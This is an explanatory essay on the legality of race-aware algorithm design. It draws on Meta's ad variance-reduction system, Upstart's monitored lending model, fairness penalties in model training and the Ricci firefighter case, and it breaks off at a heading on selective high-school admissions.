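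Suppose 60% of all ads shown to the people eligible to see a rental ad went to white users, 20% to Black users, 15% to Hispanic users and 5% to others. So far, 70% of the rental ad's showings have gone to white users, 12% to Black users, 13% to Hispanic users and 5% to others. The differences are 10, 8, 2 and 0 percentage points. The variance is half their sum, or 10%, so a tenth of the rental ad's showings would have to go to different groups to match the eligible audience.

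The system reduces the variance by raising or lowering bids. Each time a user could see an ad, Meta holds an auction. An ad's value in the auction is the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance that this user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. A model's output determines whether the system raises or lowers the bid for that user. The model's inputs are the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the user, which does not state the user's race or gender.

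The settlement allowed some variance by estimated race. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, Meta eventually had to keep that variance at or below 10% for 81% of ads. The target for the first reporting period was 72.2%, and Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, calculated that Meta had reached 77.2%.

An ad can meet the target without reaching more people. Imana and colleagues ran the same real ads in pairs, with and without Meta's system. The system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. Another method they tried, splitting an ad's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system counts showings rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count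 as perfectly balanced.

This process resembles Harvard's more than the lender's. Harvard's committee watched the racial make-up of its tentative class and could then reconsider individual candidates. Meta tracks the racial make-up of an ad's audience and changes the odds that the next user will see the ad. Leaving race out of the user's summary is a weak defense, because Meta trained the model to predict which changes would move the racial totals. Meta has a better reason than Harvard had, since it is correcting a skew that its own algorithms allegedly caused. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the original system was unlawful or whether the correction would survive a user's claim of disparate treatment.

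Meta kept using the system after the Harvard ruling. Guidehouse verified that Meta had met its targets for May to August 2024, and Ebadolahi described the system as still in use in June 2025. According to the Justice Department, court oversight under the settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended that oversight, Meta has since been free to keep, change or drop the system.

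### Defenses before and after the Harvard ruling

In 2020 Ho and Xiang warned that courts would probably treat most fairness techniques as affirmative action. They feared that the legal risk would lead government agencies to stop looking for bias. They doubted the most obvious defense, that race is only one input among many, as it was in the law-school admissions program the Court upheld in *Grutter*. The Court had struck down Michigan's undergraduate admissions system even though it also counted grades, test scores, essays and much else.

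Ho and Xiang found a better defense in government-contracting cases. Courts had sometimes let governments favour minority-owned firms if there was a "strong basis in evidence" that the government had played a part in past discrimination, and if the remedy matched the harm. Ho and Xiang applied this to Michigan's admissions points. If the university could show that its preference for the children of alumni had cost minority applicants 20 points on average, it would have grounds for giving them 20 points back. Under this approach, the size of the correction depends on the harm, whereas most fairness techniques leave it to developers' discretion. But the defense helps only those who can trace a disparity to their own conduct. As Ho and Xiang concede, an agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's data would struggle to show that it was responsible for the company's biases.

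Bent was more hopeful and thought carefully limited race-aware methods should survive strict scrutiny, partly because they resembled the program in *Grutter*. He also expected them to cause less resentment than racial points, since applicants could not easily tell that they had been denied a job because of their race. The law professor Pauline Kim later replied to both articles that many ways of reducing a model's bias are not affirmative action.

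The Harvard ruling removed much of the basis for these arguments. Both universities treated race as one factor among many, and they still lost. Good intentions did not help them, because the majority applied strict scrutiny in full "however well intentioned" the program. Bent's point about resentment also looks weaker, since Harvard's rejected applicants could not tell whether race had made the difference.

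Ho and Xiang's contracting defense survives, at least in form, because the majority accepted that a government may have a compelling interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The ruling did not address the older Title VII decisions that let employers adopt temporary affirmative action plans to correct a "manifest imbalance" in their workforce. Bent relied on those decisions, but an employer who does so now risks that the present Court would not follow them.

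### Race used only in training

Bent also argued that some methods do not classify anyone by race. If a developer sets a target for a whole group and the finished model scores each person without using race, race counts only in the aggregate. This argument does not depend on *Grutter*, and the Harvard ruling did not settle it.

To train a model, a computer repeatedly adjusts a formula to reduce some measure of its errors. A developer can add a penalty for the racial gap, so that the computer minimises

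error rate + *w* × gap in selection rates,

where *w* sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. A constraint is similar, except that the developer fixes the largest acceptable gap and the computer looks for the most accurate formula within it. Either way, the computer needs the race of past applicants to measure the gap, but the finished formula does not include race.

The lender's two models, and an invented Model C that makes ten more mistakes per 1,000 applicants, show what the penalty does:

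| Model | Error rate | Gap | Total if *w* = 0.05 | Total if *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.2125 | 0.2250 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.2063 | 0.2125 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.2110 | 0.2120 |

Without a penalty, A and B tie. The lighter penalty favours B, and the heavier one favours C. In real training, the penalty affects every adjustment to the formula, whereas the lender in the example compared two finished models.

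Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) found in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* that a model trained this way can infer race from features that correlate with it. Suppose most members of a credit union are Black, and membership does not predict repayment. An ordinary model would give membership no weight, but a model trained with a penalty can shrink the gap by adding points for it. This would help the credit union's white members but not Black applicants who bank elsewhere. With enough such features, the model could identify race so well that it would in effect set a separate cutoff for each group.

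Ho and Xiang concluded from such research that leaving race out of the final score may not prevent disparate treatment. They added that these models often give a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy than models that use race openly, which would make narrow tailoring harder to prove. The law therefore encourages developers to choose the less accurate method, even though it may not be legally safer.

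A defender of the credit-union model can say that changing an applicant's race would not change the score. A challenger can answer that the points for membership exist only because of race, which is the kind of indirect preference Roberts warned against. Bent thought that a penalty or constraint requiring equal selection rates regardless of qualifications could look like a quota.

The developer can test for this by retraining the model without the penalty and comparing the two formulas. Kleinberg and his co-authors argue that experiments like this make discrimination easier to detect in algorithms than in people, provided firms keep the training data and a record of what the computer was minimising. If the penalty added weight to credit-union membership, the challenger has found a proxy. If it only shifted weight among features that predict repayment equally well, the result is much like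 Model B. Many real models will fall in between, because most features carry some information about both race and repayment. The size of *w* is also evidence, because a lender that sets it high enough to get Model C has accepted more bad decisions in return for a smaller racial gap, while the lender that chose Model B did not have to.

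## Upstart's loan model and the search for less discriminatory algorithms

A real lender usually has one finished model, not two like the lender in the example, so its developers have to build any alternatives. The most detailed public record of a search for alternatives concerns Upstart, a California company whose software decides on consumer loans for partner banks. An outside monitor found a version of Upstart's model that would have approved more Black applicants, but the monitor and the company never agreed on how accurate an alternative had to be.

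### How a search works

Testers need to know applicants' race, but most lenders outside the mortgage business don't have that information. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), a report by Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored Upstart, describes the usual solution. Testers use a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group, as Meta's ad system does. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half a person in each group. Testers use these estimates only to measure a model's results, and the model never receives them.

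Relman Colfax then compared approval rates and looked for alternatives only if a group's rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. The 90% threshold is stricter than the 80% rule of thumb that federal officials use for hiring. The firm did not adjust for credit scores or similar criteria at this stage, because doing so would assume that those criteria have no fairer substitute.

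Next, developers build alternatives. They can drop some of the model's features, which are the facts it uses about each applicant. They can also change its settings, such as how complex the formula may become, or its target, which is the outcome it predicts. Black and colleagues cite research on tax audits in which a new target reduced disparities without any new data. The new models predicted how much money an audit would bring in, instead of whether the taxpayer had committed fraud.

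Developers discard the alternatives that predict too poorly. Some lenders set a fixed limit, such as a 5% drop on a standard measure of accuracy. The developers then compare the remaining models' gaps, which they have to check for more than one group. In a hypothetical from the monitor, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 68% to 88% but lowers the ratio for women from 99% to 98%. The monitor could accept that trade because the ratio for women stays well above 90%. It would reject a model that pushed another group's ratio below 90% or became much less accurate for another group.

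The chosen model then needs a test on fresh data, because in a long search some models will show small gaps by chance. Suppose a lender tries 1,000 models that all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each measurement is typically off by one point. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 6.8 points, although no model is fairer than the others. Real models share test data, so their errors tend to be correlated, and the smallest measured gap is usually closer to the true one. Black and colleagues recommend testing the gap as rigorously as accuracy, on data not used in the search. They also want developers to record why they stopped searching.

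### The agreement with Upstart

Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014 and uses information about applicants' education as well as their credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organization, also raised concerns. On December 1 the three organizations signed a contract, which the fund has published as its *Auditing Agreement* (2020).

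Upstart agreed to pay up to $1.75 million for Relman Colfax to test its model as a neutral monitor, and to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart under ECOA or the Fair Housing Act while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could sue under those laws, but no one could ask a court to enforce the recommendation. Upstart denied any wrongdoing. The contract barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific test results, so the exact size of the gap is not public.

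Before the testing began, Upstart changed how it used education. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also made an adjustment for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. Upstart would treat a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000, because each is 10% above its group's average.

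This adjustment is legally riskier than anything in the monitor's later search. The finished model uses the racial make-up of the applicant's college, though not the applicant's own race, so the adjustment helps a white graduate of a historically Black college but not a Black graduate of a mostly white one. The monitor did not test whether the change narrowed the gap.

### The alternatives the monitor found

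Upstart's model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early. Upstart turns these predictions into an interest rate and refuses anyone whose rate would exceed the maximum at every eligible bank. In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate. Women were also approved less often than men, but their approval rate was more than 90% of men's. Hispanic and Asian applicants were approved more often than white applicants. A year later, Black applicants' approval rate was still less than 90% of white applicants' rate, according to the monitor's next report on the testing, also titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022).

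The monitor searched for combinations of Upstart's existing features that would shrink this gap, and retrained the model with new settings. The monitor's reports describe a tailored search, although Black and colleagues write that it tried every possible subset of features. Trying every subset is rarely practical, since even 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

To decide which alternatives were accurate enough, the monitor started from Upstart's own measure, a confidential error score on which lower is better. Upstart calculates it by cross-validation. With five parts, for example, it divides past loans into fifths, trains the model on four of them and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. It then averages the results. Because the results vary, the average is uncertain, and statisticians measure that uncertainty with the standard error:

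standard error = *s* / √*k*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the results and *k* is the number of parts.

With five parts, the standard error for Upstart's model was 10 points. The monitor reasoned that if Upstart repeated the exercise on similar loans, the new average would have a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the old one and a 95% chance of falling within 20. It called such a range an "uncertainty interval" and adopted the narrower one, 10 points either way, as its margin. Because Upstart had accepted that its own model might perform anywhere in that range, the monitor thought the company would struggle to argue that an alternative in the same range could not meet its needs.

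Most of the alternatives failed, either because their errors were too large or because they did little for the gap. The monitor concentrated on two:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Within the 10-point margin | Yes | No |
| Loan offers accepted | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |

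Model 2 helped Black applicants more than any other alternative within the margin. Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 90%, but the monitor was not prepared to recommend the trade-off. The profit figures are rough because they assume that the baseline's predictions are exactly right. The monitor had found that all three models predicted too many defaults. It also found that Model 2 predicted default as well as the baseline did, which suggests that most of Model 2's extra error was in predicting early repayment.

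Unlike Model B, neither alternative matched the baseline on the lender's own measure. The monitor's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), says this is common because developers have already tuned the baseline to do well on that measure. Black and colleagues are more optimistic about finding equally accurate alternatives, but Upstart's Model 2 supports their view only if a 4.8-point difference is negligible.

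### Why Upstart refused

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. Instead, it recommended that Upstart use its method on future versions. Upstart accepted most of this, including the 90% threshold, better testing before each update and the safeguards for other groups, but rejected the margin.

Upstart's statistical objection is a good one. Suppose that on three sets of loans, a baseline model has error scores of 80, 100 and 120, and an alternative has scores of 85, 105 and 125. The baseline's average is 100, with a standard error of about 11.5, so the alternative's average of 105 is well within the monitor's margin. But the alternative was 5 points worse on every set. Upstart's method, which measures the difference between the models on each set, would reveal this. The monitor's margin also shrinks as a lender does more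 testing. Upstart normally uses at least 15 test results, which would reduce the margin to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have qualified.

The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still be too small to matter. For evidence, it trained two simplified models on older loans. On loans from the same period, the less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it beat the other model in two of five subsets. This experiment supports the monitor's position better than the uncertainty interval does, because it shows what happened when conditions changed. But it is only one experiment on a single quarter's loans, and the monitor had used information from later loans to choose the features.

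Upstart also argued that it could not be as relaxed about accuracy as a bank, because it depends on money from lenders and investors, who care a great deal about accurate predictions. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart and require an alternative model to match the baseline's accuracy exactly. It warned that lenders applying such a rule would "rarely if ever adopt" a less discriminatory model, and that their testing could become "window-dressing".

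The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Upstart had proposed a program that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by census tract, but the monitor and the two groups declined to endorse it. Upstart also offered its own alternative model, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI*, and said its approach could substantially reduce the disparities. The monitor did not check that claim. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company called such disparities "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity.

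### A duty to search

 

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, published in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue at greater length that firms should have to search for alternatives. The Upstart monitorship supports their case, because even with Upstart's data and cooperation, the monitor took most of two years to find alternatives, and by then the model had changed.

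Under their proposal, a firm could not defend its model as necessary without proving that it had made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. It would need procedures for obtaining or estimating race data, measuring disparities, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. A court would assume that a firm without these procedures had failed in its duty. If a firm found a less discriminatory model and did not use it, the firm would have to prove that business necessity required the model it chose instead.

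The size of the search would depend on the firm's resources, the methods available and the severity of the disparity. A firm could not cite what it had already spent on its current model as a reason not to switch. It would have to pay for extra data if the resulting gain in accuracy covered the cost. The proposal requires only alternatives as accurate as the baseline, although Black and colleagues think existing law may sometimes require more. In cases against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota, for example, the CFPB proposed alternatives that would have cost the companies interest revenue.

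When they wrote, no court had decided whether firms have such a duty. Federal guidelines from 1978 tell employers to look for alternatives when they validate a hiring test, and a CFPB official said in 2023 that rigorous searches were a critical part of complying with fair-lending law. But even if a firm must look for an alternative, whether it may adopt one is a separate question. King and Wang (2024) make this distinction for employers, and connect the question of adoption to the Supreme Court's decision on New Haven's firefighter exam.

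### How far a search can go

The lender's figures illustrate the limits that Laufer and colleagues describe. To approve 500 people with no racial gap in approval rates, a model must approve 300 of the 600 white applicants and 200 of the 400 Black applicants. But 345 white and 155 Black applicants would repay, so the model must make at least 90 mistakes by refusing at least 45 white applicants who would repay and approving at least 45 Black applicants who would default.

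Models A and B each make 200 mistakes, so this limit leaves them plenty of room to reduce the gap. A lender whose model made only 50 mistakes and still approved 500 people could not reduce the gap below 8.3 percentage points without making more mistakes.

A less discriminatory model may exist but be hard to find. Laufer and colleagues proved that searching for one of a given quality is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case quickly as the problem grows. But they argue that this difficulty is unlikely to stop firms in practice. When they randomly generated alternative models and tested them on new data, some had smaller disparities, sometimes with no loss of performance. These results support a duty to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model, but not a duty to find the least discriminatory one.

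### The answer to the Harvard ruling

Black and colleagues give four reasons why the Harvard ruling does not prevent firms from searching for less discriminatory algorithms. One is that the Equal Protection Clause does not bind private firms. That is correct, but these firms can still face disparate treatment claims under the civil rights statutes.

They also argue that civil rights statutes already require firms to avoid unnecessary disparate impacts. If so, it would be strange for those statutes to punish a firm for complying. This argument is strongest in employment, where the statute itself provides for disparate-impact claims. In housing, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) says that the federal disparate-impact rule only formalized the housing department's long-held interpretation of the Fair Housing Act. For Upstart's personal loans, the argument is much weaker than it was in 2024,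 because the CFPB has since rejected disparate-impact claims under ECOA.

Their third reason is that strict scrutiny applies to racial classifications used in decisions about individuals. They say that comparing models, unlike Harvard's "tip", involves no decision about any applicant that depends on race. Finally, they say that the law has long allowed institutions to pursue equity through neutral means. The litigation over selective high schools tests that claim directly.

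Their one concession is that some techniques for reducing bias, such as training a model to equalize selection rates across groups, "may raise legal ...". They say their proposal does not involve such practices.

Pauline Kim, a co-author, had laid the groundwork for this position before the Harvard ruling in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), her reply to Ho and Xiang and to Bent. She objected that defending fairness techniques as affirmative action assumes that they discriminate against white people and need a special justification. Building a model involves many choices, and a developer can consider race in some of them without discriminating against anyone, so only the steps that do discriminate need an affirmative-action defense. Kim also rejected the ideas that a model is neutral until someone considers race and that the people it favors are entitled to keep their advantage.

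On that view, a developer who finds that a lender's records wrongly list some Black borrowers as defaulters may correct the records. The correction will change who gets a loan, but no white applicant had a right to benefit from the errors. Choosing Model B is a harder case, because Model A contained no identifiable error to correct. Kim's argument still helps the lender, since a white applicant refused under Model B has no obvious right to be assessed under Model A. The Harvard ruling does not refute that argument, because the Court left open what counts as acting on race.

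### When a computer does the comparing

The claim that comparing models involves no race-based decision about any individual is easiest to accept when a person compares two finished models, but developers usually automate the process. In ordinary tuning, a computer trains a model with each of many combinations of settings and keeps the most accurate one. Black and colleagues call it "practically trivial" to add a measure of disparity, so that the choice of model also depends on the racial gap.

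This resembles adding a penalty for the gap during training, but with tuning, each model can still learn its weights only from repayment, and the gap affects which finished model is chosen. A training penalty could lead a model to reward membership of the mostly Black credit union in the earlier example, but training only to predict repayment would not push a model to do so, whatever settings the computer tried. The claim is therefore easier to defend for automated tuning than for a training penalty.

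Choosing a model by its racial effects becomes harder to defend as the number of models grows. Many tuning programs use the results of early models to choose settings for later ones, so racial effects can influence which models the program builds as well as which one it keeps. Among thousands of models, a few will by chance give weight to features that stand in for race, and a search for the smallest racial gap will tend to favor them. A search over features can also drop a predictor of repayment because it counts against Black applicants. White applicants who do well on that feature would then lose an advantage for a racial reason, even though the finished model applies the same rules to everyone.

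A developer can answer part of this objection by checking the selected model for proxies. The monitor defined a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its link to a protected trait, and found no sign that any single input to Upstart's model was likely to be a close proxy for race. But complex models combine inputs internally, and the monitor could not test whether those combinations acted as proxies. A lender with a simple formula can offer much better proof that its search did not introduce race indirectly.

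Upstart rejected the monitor's margin to protect accuracy, but its own preferred search method is more open to legal challenge than the monitor's. The company said it had turned to "adversarial debiasing", in which a second model detects disparities in the first and sends back feedback to reduce them. Racial results can then shape the formula itself, as they can with a training penalty. This brings the method closer to the kind of training that Black and colleagues concede may be a legal problem. Upstart planned to use adversarial debiasing mainly when a group's ratio fell below 80%.

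A white applicant could also object that the search is designed to help only minority applicants. The monitor compared each minority group with white applicants and looked for alternatives only when the minority group did worse. Asian applicants had a higher approval rate than white applicants, but a gap in that direction could not prompt a search. The monitor was following disparate-impact practice, which focuses on disadvantaged groups. But ECOA protects applicants of every race, so a lender would be safer if it looked for unnecessary gaps in both directions.

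The more accuracy or profit a lender is willing to give up, the harder it also becomes to describe race as a tie-breaker. The lender that picked Model B gave up no measured accuracy, so it can say that race only broke a tie. A lender that adopted Upstart's Model 2 would have accepted a worse error score, and perhaps 3.6% less profit for its investors, to get a smaller racial gap. It could defend that choice by saying that the difference was within the normal uncertainty of its tests, or that it wanted to avoid a disparate-impact suit.

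## New Haven's firefighter exam and the timing of a race-conscious change

Upstart was already using its loan model when the monitor looked for alternatives. Other developers compare models' racial effects before scoring any applicants, or after telling applicants their results. The leading case on whether this timing matters is the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which concerned promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut.

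### The exams and their results

In late 2003, 118 firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had hired a consulting firm to design the exams for $100,000. The written part counted for 60% of the score and the oral part for 40%, as the city's contract with the firefighters' union required. Under the city's charter, officials had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers on the list. With eight lieutenant and seven captain posts open, the results were:

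| | Took lieutenant exam | Passed | Eligible at once | Took captain exam | Passed | Eligible at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43 | 25 (58.1%) | 10 | 25 | 16 (64%) | 7 |
| Black | 19 | 6 (31.6%) | 0 | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 0 |
| Hispanic | 15 | 3 (20%) | 0 | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 2 |

The Black pass rate on the captain exam was 0.59 times the white pass rate, almost the same ratio as for the lender's Model A.

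The city could not promote anyone until its Civil Service Board certified the results. The board held five public meetings in early 2004. Officials gave it lists of the candidates' races and scores without their names, and the candidates who spoke at the first meeting did not know whether they had passed. One of them, Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, said he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and spent more than $1,000 buying study materials and paying a neighbor to record them. Firefighters on both sides threatened to sue. The city's lawyer argued that promotions based on these exams would violate federal law because of the exams' disparate impact. The board split two to two, so it did not certify the results, and the city promoted no one. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued under Title VII and the Equal Protection Clause.

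### A strong basis in evidence

The trial court ruled for the city, reasoning that everyone had taken the same test and no one was promoted based on it. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed 5–4. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that "the City made its employment decision because of race," however good its intentions. The city had rejected the results because the high scorers were white, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful excuse.

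The city defended its decision by saying it feared a disparate-impact suit. The firefighters argued that such a fear could never justify disparate treatment, or could do so only if the exams had actually broken the law. The city argued that a good-faith belief was enough. The Court chose a standard between these positions, requiring an employer to have "a strong basis in evidence" to believe that it will be liable for disparate impact unless it takes the race-conscious step. The Court borrowed the phrase from constitutional cases, including the contracting cases that Ho and Xiang relied on.

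A large racial gap alone does not meet this standard, because it establishes only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that the city had refused an available, equally valid alternative with less racial impact. The city never asked the consulting firm for the technical report provided for in their contract. Its main evidence of a better method was a telephone interview with a rival consultant, who had not studied the exams in detail and who suggested certifying the results. The Court added that if minority firefighters sued over certified results, the city could defend itself on the ground that rejecting the results would have exposed it to disparate-treatment liability.

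One of the alternatives the Court considered resembles a choice between two models, neither of which uses race. The city's formula was 0.6 × written score + 0.4 × oral score. Changing the weights to 0.3 for the written exam and 0.7 for the oral would have let the city consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. Suppose one candidate scored 90 on the written exam and 70 on the oral, while another scored 74 and 88. The first candidate would rank higher under the city's formula, by 82 to 79.6, but the second would rank higher under the alternative, by 83.8 to 76.

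The Court rejected this alternative because the city had no evidence that the new weights would identify good officers equally well. It added that changing the weights could well have violated section 703(l), Title VII's ban on altering test scores on the basis of race. The Court was firmer about "banding", or rounding scores so that more candidates tie. It said the city would have broken the law if it had seen the results and then adopted banding to make minority scores look higher. So an employer can violate Title VII by switching to a formula that treats every candidate alike, if it does so after seeing the scores and for a racial reason.

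In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg cites a 1996 survey in which the median weight for the written exam was 30% among cities that used one. She also notes that nearby Bridgeport had given its oral exam more weight than its written one, and that a firefighters' representative reported that minorities were then fairly represented in the results. The majority did not suggest that Bridgeport had done anything wrong.

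### Designing a test before anyone takes it

In the passage most important for model builders, Kennedy wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, "before administering a test or practice, how to design that test or practice" to give people of every race a fair opportunity. But once the employer has established the process and made its criteria clear, it may not discard the results for racial reasons without a strong basis in evidence.

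When New Haven's consultants surveyed officers to find out what the jobs required, they deliberately included a disproportionate number of minority firefighters. They also put two minority members on each three-person panel that judged the oral exam. Kennedy counted this care about racial participation in the city's favor and called the process "open and fair".

This passage is a limited precedent for choosing a model. The city had not redesigned its exam, so the Court did not need the passage to decide the case, and lower courts are not strictly bound by it. Kennedy referred to a fair opportunity, which differs from a smaller gap in selection rates, and he had warned a few pages earlier against employers pursuing their "preferred racial balance". New Haven's consultants also had no table showing how each racial group would score under each possible design, whereas a developer with data on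 past applicants can produce one in minutes.

### Reliance or motive

On one reading of *Ricci*, the city was wrong to take results away from identified people who had relied on the exam, so timing is crucial. On the other, the city was wrong to act because of race at all. Timing is then secondary, because the candidates' months of study only made the injury worse.

Pauline Kim defends the reliance reading in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). She imagines a company that gets thousands of applications a month for call-center jobs and uses an algorithm to pick the top 10% for further review. After several months, the company finds that the algorithm disproportionately screens out minority applicants, traces the problem to some of the data and changes the model. Kim argues that *Ricci* does not prevent this. Kennedy stressed the "high, and justified, expectations" of candidates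 who had prepared on the city's terms, but call-center applicants have no reason to expect that the criteria will never change. They also can't have prepared for a formula they have never seen.

Kim cites two later decisions in support. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a white officer had the top score on an old promotion exam, but the city adopted a new exam and promoted someone else. A federal appeals court rejected his claim and said it would fail even if the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results. In *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon* (2010), a white firefighter near the top of a promotion list lost his chance when the list expired while city lawyers reviewed complaints from minority firefighters, and his claim also failed.

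Both decisions help employers that change their methods for the future. But Buffalo had spent more than a year preparing to revise its exam, and an expert had told the city that the old exam relied on a 30-year-old analysis of the job. A developer who picks Model B only because its racial gap is smaller has no such independent reason.

The order of Kennedy's argument supports the motive reading. He found that the city had acted because of race before he discussed the candidates' expectations. He used those expectations later to explain why the city's defense should be hard to prove, and wrote that the injury arose "in part" from them. Justice Scalia, in a concurrence mainly about whether disparate-impact law is constitutional, wrote that an employer who designs its hiring practices to achieve a racial quota still discriminates, "just one step up the chain". The motive reading also fits the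 broad reading of the Harvard ruling, which would bar an institution from choosing even a neutral rule for a racial reason.

The motive reading is harder to reconcile with Kennedy's passage on test design. He approved of employers planning a test so that every race has a fair chance, and an employer who does that is already acting with race in mind. Supporters of the motive reading could answer that he meant removing unfair questions, not choosing a test for its results by race. The reliance reading explains more of the opinion, but a court that wanted to adopt the motive reading could quote Kennedy at length.

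Computer scientists and lawyers writing about algorithms have tended to be cautious. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) warned that correcting an algorithm's results after the fact would trigger the same legal analysis as New Haven's decision, and that the law may also bar users from revising their processes afterwards. Kim agrees that New Haven could not take back its results, but objects to extending *Ricci* to a revised process, because the next applicants have not been scored. In an earlier article, which Kim quotes, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, one of Kroll's co-authors, took the stricter view that once an employer starts hiring with a model, it needs a strong basis in evidence to correct the model.

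### Four moments in a model's life

*Ricci* and the two later cases were about exams and promotion lists, not statistical models, so applying them to models is a matter of inference. They also interpret Title VII. Lenders are subject to other statutes, though Kim expects the same principles to carry over. The two readings would probably lead to these results:

| When the firm makes its race-conscious choice | Reliance reading | Motive reading |
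|---|---|---|
| Among untested designs | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| After a trial on past data | Lawful | Doubtful |
| When replacing a deployed model for future applicants | Lawful, unless they relied on the old criteria | Needs a strong basis in evidence |
| When rescoring people it has already scored | Needs a strong basis in evidence | Needs a strong basis in evidence |

Choosing among untested designs is the safest course. An employer might give an interview more weight than a written test, knowing that written tests usually produce larger racial gaps. That is the kind of planning Kennedy described, and no rejected applicant could show that a different design would have helped them. But early timing doesn't excuse a racial classification, such as letting an algorithm use each applicant's race to predict who would make a good captain, as Bent imagines.

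A trial on past data shows the developer each model's racial results without changing the outcome for anyone in the data. Upstart's monitor ran such trials. They take place before the model is used on new applicants, so they fit the wording of Kennedy's passage. On the motive reading, though, a developer who chooses a model because of the trial's racial totals has done much the same thing as New Haven's board.

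The lender choosing between Models A and B takes a greater risk if its 1,000 applicants are still waiting for a decision, because it would then have a record of at least 30 white applicants whom Model A approved and Model B refused. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim's later article, argues that model multiplicity makes it hard for people refused under a revised model to show that they would otherwise have been selected. That argument is much weaker when the lender has run both models on the same people. The applicants don't know what Model A predicted, but New Haven's candidates didn't know their results either when the board first met. The lender's best defense is that it never promised to use Model A, whereas New Haven had told its candidates exactly how it would choose. The lender could avoid most of the problem by comparing the models on past applicants and committing to one before scoring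 new applicants.

On the reliance reading, an employer can safely replace a deployed model for future applicants unless it has published its criteria, told people how to prepare or kept a ranked list of candidates. On the motive reading, the employer needs a strong basis in evidence, which a search for less discriminatory algorithms can supply. New Haven lost partly because it could not show that an equally valid alternative existed. An employer with good tests showing that Model B is as accurate as Model A has much better evidence. The table of models would both prove that race was a reason for the change and help to justify it.

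This defense depends on a real threat of disparate-impact liability, which employers face under Title VII but a lender that makes only car loans may no longer face under ECOA. The defense is also weaker for a slightly less accurate alternative such as Upstart's Model 2, which a court might not consider equally valid. For public employers, the defense is uncertain because the Supreme Court did not decide whether a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Equal Protection Clause.

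Rescoring people carries the most legal risk on either reading. If the lender approved applicants under Model A, saw the racial gap, and withdrew some approvals after running Model B, it would be doing what New Haven did. An employer that rescored a test because of a racial gap could also violate section 703(l). Fixing an error is different because the reason for the change is the error, not the racial totals. New Haven's consultants threw out at least one exam question for a problem with the question itself after a challenge, and they gave every candidate credit for it. The Court cited this as evidence that they had handled complaints properly.

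Kroll and colleagues call designing for nondiscrimination from the start "the safest path". But Kim points out that a carefully designed model can still be biased by things outside its code, such as prejudiced supervisors' ratings of past employees, and that developers can detect this only by examining the model's actual results. A developer looking for a less discriminatory algorithm also has to measure results by race. The least risky time to do that is during a trial on past data, before the firm has scored any applicants or told them how it will choose.

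## Selective high schools that changed neutral admissions rules

Several school districts have replaced one neutral admissions rule with another, partly in the hope of admitting more Black and Hispanic students. Their cases are the closest tests so far of choosing neutral means for their racial effects. Because the new rules apply to future applicants, fewer people can complain of broken expectations than in New Haven, where the city discarded the results of an exam that firefighters had studied for. Courts therefore have to address motive more directly. Appeals courts have disagreed about these cases, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear one.

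### The new rules at Thomas Jefferson High School

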